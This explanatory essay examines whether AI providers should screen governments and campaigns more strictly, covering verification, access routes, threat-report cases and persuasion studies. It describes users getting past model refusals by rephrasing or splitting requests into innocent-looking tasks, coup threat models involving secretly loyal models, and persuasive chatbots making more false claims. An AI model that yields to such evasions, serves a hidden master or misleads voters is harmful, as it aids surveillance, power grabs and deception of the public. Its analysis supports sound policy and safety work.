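# Should AI Providers Apply Heightened Screening to Governments and Political Campaigns?

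## What customer screening is and how AI companies sell to states and campaigns

Customer screening means finding out who a buyer is and what it wants a product for, and treating some buyers more strictly based on the answer. Banks screen for money launderers, and exporters of sensitive goods screen for buyers who might pass the goods to a weapons programme. AI providers, the companies that give others access to an AI model, adopted parts of the practice more recently. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) now ask some customers for identity documents or company records.

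Suppose a defence ministry wants an AI provider's model to summarise intelligence reports, a city police force wants it to write up incidents from body-camera audio, and the campaign of a candidate challenging the sitting mayor wants help with speeches and letters to voters. A law firm with similar drafting work could simply sign up and start. The provider has to decide whether to treat these three customers the same way. Most of what they want is clerical, which favours equal treatment. But the ministry commands soldiers, the police can arrest people and the candidate may end up running the city, so misuse by any of them could do damage that a law firm's misuse mostly could not. Providers face the same decision with government customers in general (public bodies at home or abroad, and contractors buying for them) and with campaign customers (candidates, parties, political committees and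 their consultants).

### Checks, terms and monitoring

Heightened screening means treating a class of customers more cautiously than others. A provider can vet these customers further before granting access, set stricter terms for them, or monitor their use more closely afterwards.

OpenAI's procedure for organisations is a reasonable example of checks before access. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply its legal name, address and registration number and describe its activities or intended use. OpenAI may compare these details with official records and run a "compliance or risk screening". A customer that fails keeps the access it already had, so the check restricts only particular products and models. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar procedure, which the company is introducing "for a few use cases". Neither procedure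 singles out public bodies or campaigns.

Tighter terms are restrictions in a contract or in the usage policy, the provider's published rules on what customers may do with its models. For example, a provider might sell a police force its report-writing tool on the condition that officers don't ask it whom to arrest.

Monitoring covers what a customer does after gaining access. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a Safeguards Team looks for violations, and the company may warn a customer, throttle its traffic, or suspend or end its access. Closer monitoring of one class of customers could mean having people, as well as software, read a sample of what those customers send.

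A provider can mix these. It could check a ministry thoroughly and then give it looser terms than anyone else gets.

### Rules about customers and rules about uses

A customer-based rule depends on who the customer is. In the April 2025 version of its code of conduct for business AI services, Microsoft forbids facial recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States". Other customers can apply for Microsoft's approval to identify people by their faces, but these departments cannot get it for any purpose.

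A use-based rule restricts what customers do, regardless of who they are. Anthropic takes this approach. Its policy "focuses on how our products and services are used" and rules out no industry as such. No one, whether a political party or a private individual, may use Claude to make mass automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin, to fabricate a candidate's endorsement, or to keep people from voting by deceiving them.

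The two types overlap, because some use-based rules mainly affect one kind of customer. Anthropic also forbids customers to pick out content to censor on behalf of a government organisation, a use-based rule that only a government or someone working for one could break. Microsoft forbids simulating a politician's voice or image, even with the politician's consent. That rule applies to every customer, but it is most likely to affect a campaign that wants to use its own candidate's voice in a recorded message. Rules on political campaigning, such as OpenAI's, also mostly affect campaigns.

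Customer-based exceptions can also loosen the rules. Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Microsoft's code is stricter with police than with other customers on faces, but it makes an exception that lets a law enforcement or government body infer sensitive information about people, such as their religion or nationality, without their consent. The use must be lawful, the body must answer to a court, and the country must have an independent judiciary.

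### Know-your-customer checks

Know-your-customer checks (KYC) are the steps a business takes to establish who a customer is, who owns or controls it, and what it wants the service for. The term comes from finance, where many countries require banks to vet customers and report suspicious transactions, as Lawfare explains. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that companies renting out computing power run such checks on the AI developers who rent it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes a version in which an AI company checks its own users. The company would verify identity, ask about intended use, build a risk profile for each customer, watch inputs and outputs for suspicious patterns, and report what it finds to law enforcement. BlueDot Impact warns that the checks would take money and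 time, which could keep out some people and small businesses, and would reduce privacy by linking verified names to intimate conversations. It does not discuss government customers, where the police receiving a report may be part of the customer being reported.

### Customer tiers

Checking every customer thoroughly would cost too much, so a screener usually sorts customers into tiers, risk classes that determine which checks, terms and monitoring each customer gets. AI companies already use "tier" to mean a spending limit. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that providers have in place, lists OpenAI's usage tiers, which a customer moves up automatically as it pays more, and Anthropic's, whose standard top tier stops at $200,000 a month. A ministry could move up these tiers without anyone asking what it was doing.

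*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers closer to the banking sense. People could use deliberately limited educational models anonymously, stronger models would require registration and identification, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, for vetted purposes. The tier depends on how capable the model is, and the customer's identity matters mainly in the top tier.

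Something like that top tier existed for a while in 2026, when the US government vetted customers. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June only to customers approved by the Trump administration, while officials reviewed the model's cybersecurity risks. OpenAI complied but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

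### Routes to access

How much screening a provider can do depends heavily on how the customer reaches the model.

With a consumer subscription, the provider runs the whole service and can examine the conversations, but it often knows little about who the user is. OpenAI writes in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it asks for identity documents "occasionally". According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic's policy from July 2026 allows it to ask for a selfie and a passport or driving licence, and a spokesman said this applied to a small subset of accounts that the company had flagged but not banned. A campaign volunteer or ministry official on a personal subscription therefore looks like any other subscriber unless their requests reveal their job.

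The programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive the answer. The provider knows the account holder better here, and may have verified it as a business, but loses sight of the people who use the customer's software. A consultant who builds a voter-messaging tool on an API and sells it to twenty candidates can look to the provider like one small software firm. Anthropic applies its usage policy to the end users of such products, but deals directly only with the firm.

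Cloud resellers sit between AI developers and customers. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models and tells customers that their prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft monitors for abuse with software that looks for signs of misuse, and its employees can read material the software flags. Customers can apply to have the data storage and human review involved in this monitoring switched off, though automated review may still run.

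A model's maker can require monitoring that another company performs. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains in *Data retention* that it offers two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, only to customers who let AWS keep their inputs and outputs for up to 30 days and have its staff review them, because Anthropic requires human review. Anthropic does not receive the content, but it decides which customers are exempt from retention, so it can exempt an agency whose traffic it has never seen. Under terms that Anthropic (2024) published for Claude on Google's cloud, the company learned the volume of a customer's usage but not the content. It could ask the customer to help verify its identity and use, though usage volume alone gave it little reason to ask.

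Contractors can add more steps between a government user and the AI provider. Axon, which sells equipment and software to police forces, built a tool called Draft One that writes police reports from body-camera audio. Microsoft's *Axon enhances public safety and cuts report-writing time in half* (2024) describes how the tool runs on OpenAI's models through Azure, so an officer's request passes through Axon and Microsoft before it reaches an OpenAI model. The AI's role can be hard to trace within police departments too. EFF, a digital-rights group, examined public records from departments using Draft One and found it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report the AI had written. Baker Botts' *GSA's new AI clause*, a law firm's briefing, gives the example of a smaller contractor, a 200-person company that sells document analysis to the US Department of Veterans Affairs and whose only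 agreement with the AI provider is a standard click-through contract. The provider may not learn from such a contract that the account is used to serve a federal department.

Governments can also buy directly from AI providers. Sometimes they get a commercial product with the necessary security approvals. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that US agencies could use the GPT-5.6 models through an edition of ChatGPT Enterprise authorised under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. Sometimes they get a model adapted to them. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described records, obtained by the Intercept by suing the government, that include a military request to OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". When a government buys directly, the provider knows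 who the customer is because it negotiated the contract. How much it knows about use depends on what the contract allows, and its ordinary monitoring presumably does not run on a classified network. The request for minimal refusals matters because a model's refusal is one of the few safeguards that works when nobody at the provider is watching.

Across these routes, providers seldom know both who the customer is and how the customer uses the model. With consumer accounts, the provider can see the content but doesn't know who the user is. With direct government contracts, it usually knows the customer but can't see the content. When a cloud company or contractor resells the model, the model's developer may know neither.

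### When screening by customer works

For a provider to get anything out of sorting customers by who they are, four things have to hold.

1. Identity predicts misuse. If ministries and campaigns misuse models no more often than other customers, and no more harmfully, the effort goes to the wrong people.
2. The screener can see identity and use. A provider cannot sort customers it does not recognise, or enforce terms against conduct it cannot observe.
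3. A refused customer has no easy substitute. Otherwise the refusal loses a sale and prevents nothing.
4. The law backs the screener. A customer that writes the rules, or can punish a supplier for refusing, may otherwise simply override the screening.

AI companies' need to know who their customers are was evident in June 2026, when the US government blocked foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. O'Brien reported that Anthropic took both offline. IAPP's *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, adds that Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying. If Anthropic could have reliably identified its foreign users, it would probably have blocked only them. Nationality is also easier to establish than whether an account belongs to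 a front for a security service.

It is hard for an AI company to deny the Pentagon AI models, because the department can turn to a competitor. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported at the end of August that the department's staff could now choose among models from three companies. Less than two weeks later, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a fast-tracked migration of classified work away from Anthropic after the two fell out over contract terms. Moving systems takes work, but the department had an alternative, and a small campaign would have less to move.

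AI providers differ from banks most in legal backing, because governments require banks to screen customers. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, circulated a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its "any lawful use" term would have let the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the provider. The draft would also have barred the model from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, a law firm's comparison of the drafts, reports that the June revision dropped both terms and limited the government's licence to the purposes in each contract. The revision leaves providers room to negotiate limits, but unlike banks, they still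 have no statute to cite when an agency objects.

### Four positions

Some people want providers to screen governments and campaigns more closely than other customers because of what these customers could do with a capable model. They could watch a whole population, flood an electorate with tailored messages, or, at the extreme, help a small group take control of a state and escape the existing checks on its power (power concentration). Courts can usually repair some of the harm a bad law firm does to its clients and opponents, but they are unlikely to repair harm done by a government that has captured them, and the provider may be one of the few parties outside that government's control. The argument depends on the claim that a customer's identity predicts misuse, or at least how bad the misuse would be.

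Others would screen uses, regardless of who the customer is. A ban on deceiving voters applies to a party, its consultant and an impostor alike, while a rule about parties misses anyone who hides their connection to one. Screening by use also avoids treating a ministry's canteen office like its intelligence service, and the provider does not have to decide which political organisations deserve suspicion. But the text of a request often does not show what the use is. A historian and a secret police officer could both submit a list of people who attended a demonstration, and the provider needs to know who is asking to tell the two uses apart.

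A third view is that legislatures, courts and voters should set the limits on governments. On this view, an AI company that decides which military operations or police methods are acceptable is exercising public power without public consent. GSA's March draft put roughly this position into contract language. Critics answer that the law often lags behind what new tools make possible, that a government can change the law or interpret it loosely, and that suppliers are ordinarily free to decline a sale. The argument also applies less well to campaigns, which hold no public authority and whose conduct may help decide the election that is supposed to act as a check.

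Finally, some would give public bodies more latitude than private customers, because public bodies have legal mandates and answer to the public for how they carry them out. In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic says it has written "contractual exceptions" to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". Microsoft's condition about independent courts rests on similar reasoning. This approach still requires heightened screening, though it is often taken as the opposite, because someone has to select the agencies and judge whether a country's courts are independent. Those checks before access are closer than any a law firm would face.

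## Whether government customers carry special risks

The case for treating governments as riskier customers than, say, law firms is mostly about how much damage their misuse could do, not how often they misuse models. A state can use AI to replace people who might have refused to take part in an abuse, and to watch its population more closely than its staff could. These risks overlap, but a government could build the surveillance without planning to seize power.

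### Replacing the people who can refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to shut down a parliament needs soldiers to surround it, police to arrest its members and officials to do the paperwork, and any of them can refuse, stall or leak the plan. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it said the quick vote had been possible partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

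*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group no longer has to persuade thousands of people to cooperate. Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, explains the argument in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The paper names three risk factors.

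- **Singular loyalty.** A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Armies have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, since a tool that balks at lawful orders is a poor tool, but the same obedience would serve an unlawful order equally well.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone with control over training could build a model that passes its security tests and later acts for a hidden master, perhaps after an army has installed it.
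- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have much better AI than everyone else for planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. Courts, journalists and opposition parties would then struggle to notice what was happening, let alone resist it.

The paper recommends that AI developers write rules against helping with a coup and enforce them on everyone, including government customers and the developers' own executives. It also recommends that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several parties, so that no group has sole access to them. It recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

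This advice supports heightened screening only in part. It fairly directly supports tighter terms for an army. But checks that give the best models only to an approved group of customers, as the government-vetted release of GPT-5.6 Sol briefly did, would make exclusive access worse. Screening customers also doesn't address secret loyalties that arise inside the developer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own models internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually use it to gather power.

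The argument is closest to current practice in desk work, and soldiering is the furthest from it. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit that used to have many teams of analysts and is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. It's less clear that the change removed a check on the state, because people who take jobs in such a unit probably seldom refuse the work. The state may mostly have saved on salaries, although a smaller staff also means fewer people who could leak.

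Later work has shifted attention from coups to sitting governments. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a threat model of how civilian control of a state could fail, cites research finding that elected executives who expand their own powers now erode democracies more often than classic coups do. This matters to AI providers because the sitting executive also controls the procurement budget. The paper also observes that AI would increase a state's capacity while making its leaders dependent on providers. A provider could then refuse an order much as an officer can, as long as the model runs somewhere the provider can switch it off.

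*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that concentrated power alone is not enough to show that catastrophe would follow, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. South Korea had several such means: parliament voted, crowds gathered outside it, and a court ruled against the president. Replacing the soldiers with obedient machines would have directly removed only one check, the soldiers' hesitation. But lawmakers had to get past the cordon to vote, so losing that check could also have prevented the vote.

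A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* warns that people who use AI to take over a country have to trust the AI with the job and can't easily use other humans to control it. If the AI has aims of its own, it, rather than they, may end up controlling the country.

### Building profiles from data already collected

Long before language models existed, states could collect far more information than they could read. A person might post on two social networks under different names, appear in a few photographs of protests, drive past number-plate readers and carry a phone whose apps sell location data. An agency may be able to hold each of these records lawfully, but each is nearly useless alone. Linking them might take an analyst days, so the agency would do it only for people it already suspected.

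A model can build a profile of everyone. It reads each post and records the person's location, age group and political leaning, along with a level of confidence. It then matches names, places and habits across sources, summarizes each person, and ranks them by whatever trait interests the agency. The agency no longer needs to start with a suspect because it can pick suspects from the ranking.

Anthropic found users taking most of these steps. A company that appears to be a commercial intelligence vendor fed Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and got back each poster's likely demographic group, location and politics, with confidence ratings. An operator aligned with the Chinese government turned messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles of people connected to Uyghur fighters in Syria. The profiles recorded money troubles, separation from family and disillusionment,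 which a recruiter could exploit. Neither task needs a very accurate model, and even a low error rate affects many people at scale. A system covering 25 million phones that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would put 25,000 people under suspicion.

Privacy law often focuses more on how an agency obtains a record than on what it infers from the millions of records it already has. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people generally lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a third party such as a bank or telephone company. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for the location history that phone companies hold, but the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for location data it buys. The European Union's AI Act restricts some inferences, such as predicting from a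 profile alone that someone will commit a crime, but it exempts military and national security uses. A contract for "any lawful use" can therefore permit a great deal of profiling. Mass domestic surveillance was one of the two uses Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. The lower cost matters because cost was one of the main things protecting people whom a government wanted to watch but couldn't afford to. Justice Samuel Alito made much the same point in *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about tracking a car by satellite, when he wrote that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were practical ones.

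### What providers have caught state-linked users doing

AI providers publish threat reports about users they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, though that total includes both criminals and states. The clearest state-linked cases since then come from Anthropic's September report and from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026).

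| Source | Users | Accounts | What they attempted | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service | 1 | Building a platform to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | Mali deployed it, running on other models |
| Anthropic | Two units linked to Iranian security bodies | 16 | Writing surveillance software and analysing 155,216 tweets | Picked out 39 opposition accounts; one identity-harvesting tool went into use |
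| Anthropic | Users linked to Chinese municipal police and state security | 3 | Writing daily monitoring reports and profiling activists | Named 10 citizens for "control"; their fate is unknown |
| Anthropic | Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | 1 | Running about 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-writing UN testimony | Posts spread on several platforms; no confirmation that anyone delivered the testimony |
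| OpenAI | Person associated with Chinese law enforcement | 1 | Planning a smear campaign against Japan's Sanae Takaichi | The model refused; the campaign went ahead with almost no audience |
| OpenAI | Two groups in China, one probably a contractor for provincial governments | 2 clusters | Writing posts about US data centres and tariffs | Little or no engagement |

The propaganda mostly failed where anyone could measure its reach. OpenAI's investigators found that no YouTube video they checked from the campaign against Takaichi had more than four views, and the most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. Surveillance has no similar public measure of its effects. A provider can see that a model helped name ten people for "control", which in this system can mean coercive questioning, but not whether police then went to their homes.

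Google's reports are more about hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) found attackers using AI-enabled malware that can change its behaviour while it runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that many government-backed groups were using AI throughout their attacks in late 2025, especially to research targets and trick people into giving up access. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move to "industrial-scale" use. Anthropic's report includes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. These cases show that intelligence services want capable models. They are weaker evidence about what a ministry with an ordinary contract would do, because these services were attacking foreigners and hiding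 who they were.

The models' refusals helped somewhat. When a user asked OpenAI's model for a system to monitor online opinion, it wrote about 500 words on storing and managing data but did not explain how to collect it. Claude refused one request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased it, Claude gave guidance naming the ten citizens. In another Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did worse when the user split the work into small, innocent-looking programming tasks. In Mali, the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes dossiers, a change that a telephone company's lawyer might have questioned.

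Hardly any of these users would have identified themselves as government customers. They were individuals, contractors and officials on ordinary accounts, some using VPNs from countries where the provider offers no service. A check that asked declared public bodies for extra documents would have missed them. The providers found them by monitoring what they did, and several revealed their affiliations. A user in the religious-affairs case mentioned being an information security officer for the Chinese state, and the Iranian propagandists kept naming their own institutions.

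#### Why the reports can't settle how risky governments are

Threat reports from AI companies describe cases of misuse but don't include how many public bodies use the models harmlessly, so readers can't tell from them whether governments misuse the models more often than other customers do. Anthropic also writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, and OpenAI called its October 2025 findings on China a "limited snapshot" of what appeared to be individual rather than institutional use.

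Providers also see only their own platforms. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid this monitoring. Much of what the users wrote about themselves is also unverified. The person in OpenAI's February report described 300 operators working in a single province, but may have given that number to impress a superior.

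The most serious gap in the providers' reports concerns democracies. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so a Chinese police officer who uses them breaks their rules by using them at all. A US agency with a negotiated contract does not, and if it runs the model on a classified network, the provider may see none of its activity. Providers also have commercial reasons not to embarrass a large customer. The reports do cover countries that are not US adversaries, including Mali and the United Arab Emirates. They describe no abuse by the agencies that buy most openly, but that is weak evidence that there is none.

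### Published model rules on illegitimate power

If models reliably refused to help anyone seize power, a provider would have less need to know who was asking. Anthropic has gone furthest in writing such a rule. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says Claude's refusal should help prevent illegitimate power grabs, as refusals by soldiers and officials have. Under the document, Claude must never help a person or group trying to seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. In less extreme cases, it should weigh whether power was won by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press still constrain it, and whether its holders act openly. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, highlights the document's comparison of Claude to a soldier who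 refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and notes that the rule applies even when the request comes from Anthropic.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* concentrates on harmful acts. Its "red-line principles" rule out using OpenAI's models for crimes against humanity, persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. OpenAI is reluctant to have its models judge more broadly. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of the social good, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

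Anthropic's approach could catch an unfamiliar kind of power grab that a list of banned acts would miss. But it relies on the model recognising the power grab, and the individual steps can look routine. Governments lawfully move regiments, suspend judges' pay and draft televised addresses. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argues that the constitution leaves it extremely unclear how Claude should act when the people entitled to instruct it are themselves illegitimate. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not every specialised one, so a government that buys an adapted model may get one with different rules. A provider that relies on model rules therefore still has to decide which governments can have an exception to them.

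### Objections to singling out governments

Most government work with AI is presumably routine, such as summarising consultations, translating leaflets and fixing old software. A rule aimed at coups would slow all of this down, which is a good reason not to put every public body through the same checks. But governments can still be riskier customers than private firms, even if they misuse AI less often, because their misuse could do more harm. To take invented numbers, if a ministry were ten times less likely than a private firm to misuse a model, but its misuse would do a thousand times as much harm, the expected harm would be a hundred times greater. The real numbers are unknown, but screening can be justified even when misuse is very rare.

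Another objection is that AI companies lack the legitimacy of an elected government. A Lawfare article about Claude's constitution asks where a company would get the power to confer constitutional authority. The usual reply is that suppliers are free to decline a sale. This is more convincing when there are many suppliers than when only a few companies make the strongest models, because terms they all adopted would restrict a government much as a law does. But an elected government's claim to deference depends on the elections, courts and press that keep it accountable, so its having won the last election is a poor reason to help an official weaken them.

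The provider may also be the more dangerous party. A company that decides which states get powerful AI holds unaccountable power, and the scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors* begins with an executive rather than a general. The companies partly concede this. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published principles in April that oppose the concentration of power in a few companies. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, though Anthropic writes that rule, trains the model on it and can change it. Outside audits, published criteria and several competing suppliers would help. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* draws a comparison with the old practice of dividing armed force among rival units, and argues that this approach carries over to computing only if no single coalition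 can block every route to recovery. A provider able to refuse a government would fail that test if nobody could refuse the provider. Still, this objection applies more to secret, discretionary vetting than to stricter terms that everyone can read.

The last objection is that if providers withhold models from democracies, autocracies may pull ahead, because their own suppliers won't refuse them. The threat reports give this some support. The user in OpenAI's February report described provincial teams working with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and run, and Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's enforcement became too much trouble. Refusing an allied army therefore does little to keep its rivals from using AI. But the objection is strongest for uses such as cyber defence or military intelligence, where governments compete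 directly with their rivals. A government doesn't need to profile its own citizens to keep up with China, and a provider could refuse that use while selling its models for the others. That limit would be harder to enforce in practice, because software that profiles foreigners can also profile citizens.

### Whether "government" is the right category

Government customers range from water authorities to secret police, so a provider might predict harm better from the type of agency, the strength of its oversight, or what it plans to do than from government status alone.

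The type of agency is the easiest factor to check. Many of the users in Anthropic's surveillance cases had links to police, intelligence or paramilitary bodies, which can detain people and often work in secret. But an agency's name can be misleading. One of the Iranian propaganda operations belonged to an organisation under the culture ministry, and a religious affairs office sounds harmless to someone who doesn't know what such offices do in China. Contractors can also make the agency harder to identify. The Malian platform, for example, came from a single consultant.

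Oversight is probably a better guide to how bad misuse could get. An agency that needs a judge's permission, answers to a legislature and has to disclose its records will find it harder to start or continue an abuse. But assessing oversight is awkward for a company, because it would have to rate the courts of countries where it wants to do business, and a rating can go out of date. South Korea would have passed most tests of judicial independence when its president declared martial law, and its institutions did hold. If an executive instead weakened those institutions over several years, the country would pass at first and fail only after the software was in place.

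Rules about use target the harm most directly. A ban on building dossiers on people because of their religion or politics, for example, also covers contractors and front companies. For a town council on a monitored service, a provider can mostly rely on such rules and investigate further if it sees something suspicious. It can't do that for an intelligence agency on a classified network, because it will never see how the agency uses the system. It has to judge by what it can learn before the sale, mainly who the agency is and who can stop it from misusing the system.

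## Whether campaign customers carry special risks

A provider might treat a political campaign more cautiously than a law firm, even though neither can arrest people or search their homes. A campaign that wins by deceiving voters puts its candidate into office, and courts rarely rerun elections. Many campaigns also shut down after election day, so in the final weeks the threat of losing an account afterward does little to deter them. But campaigns exist to persuade people, often with one-sided arguments, so a provider can't sensibly treat persuasion itself as misuse.

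### Ordinary campaigning and deception

Most worries about campaigns' use of AI concern four practices, each of which has an ordinary and a dishonest version: persuading voters at scale, using personal data to target them, faking media, and discouraging people from voting.

| Use | Ordinary politics | Deceptive or unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion at scale | Drafting speeches, or answering voters' texts with a labelled chatbot | Running hundreds of accounts that pose as local voters |
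| Targeting by personal data | Sending farmers the candidate's farm policy | Profiling people by religion or health where privacy law forbids it |
| Faked media | An obvious cartoon of an opponent, or generated footage of a handshake | A realistic video of an opponent saying something they never said |
| Discouraging voting | Telling an opponent's supporters that their candidate has let them down | Giving out a false polling date, or threatening people who vote |

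Campaigns did most of the things in the middle column, or something close to them, long before AI, and a model mostly makes them cheaper. The right-hand column includes both crimes and acts that are dishonest but legal. In the United States, threatening voters is a federal crime and many states forbid lying to them about when or where to vote, but courts protect a good deal of false speech about opponents. The law on faked video is patchier. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, counts more than 30 states that regulate AI-generated media in political advertising, usually by requiring a label, but no federal law that does so.

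Some cases are hard to classify. In the 2026 midterms, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign arm, released a realistic AI video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports that the fake Talarico recited social media posts the real one had written years earlier, and that the words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner. The posts were genuine, but he never read them on camera.

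The best-known attempt to use AI to keep people from voting came in January 2024, when thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for Biden's primary rival Dean Phillips, arranged the call. The Phillips campaign said it hadn't known about it. Federal regulators fined Kramer $6 million, but even a case this blatant was hard to prosecute, and a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression in 2025.

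### What the persuasion experiments found

Two large studies from December 2025 are the main evidence that chatbots can change political views. In the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with one of 19 models. The model tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 issues, and the chats lasted nine minutes on average. When the model's only instruction was to be as persuasive as it could, people moved about 8 points further towards its position than a control group. A conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

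Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and assigned each to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. One of the researchers told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect", and it was smaller than the effects on policy issues, probably because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump. The team also found effects in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections.

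Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI models against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and earned bonuses for doing well. The models still moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

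#### What made the models persuasive

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. In the 2025 study, an instruction to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while instructions to appeal to people's moral values or to listen sympathetically did worse than the basic prompt. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind, had the chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. A party that a provider turned away could therefore build something comparable on modest hardware, though it would need a technical team.

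The debaters lost mainly because they wrote less. They wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Campaigns that text voters face a similar limit, since few people read 300-word texts from a candidate. AI probably helps these campaigns less by making each chat more convincing than by letting them hold more chats without recruiting volunteers.

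#### What happened to accuracy

Persuasive models made more false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a newer version of GPT-4o to use facts in its arguments, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. About 30% of claims were inaccurate under the combination of model, prompt and training they estimated would be most persuasive, compared with 16% on average. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to make up evidence made more false claims without changing more minds. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to make many claims runs out of good ones.

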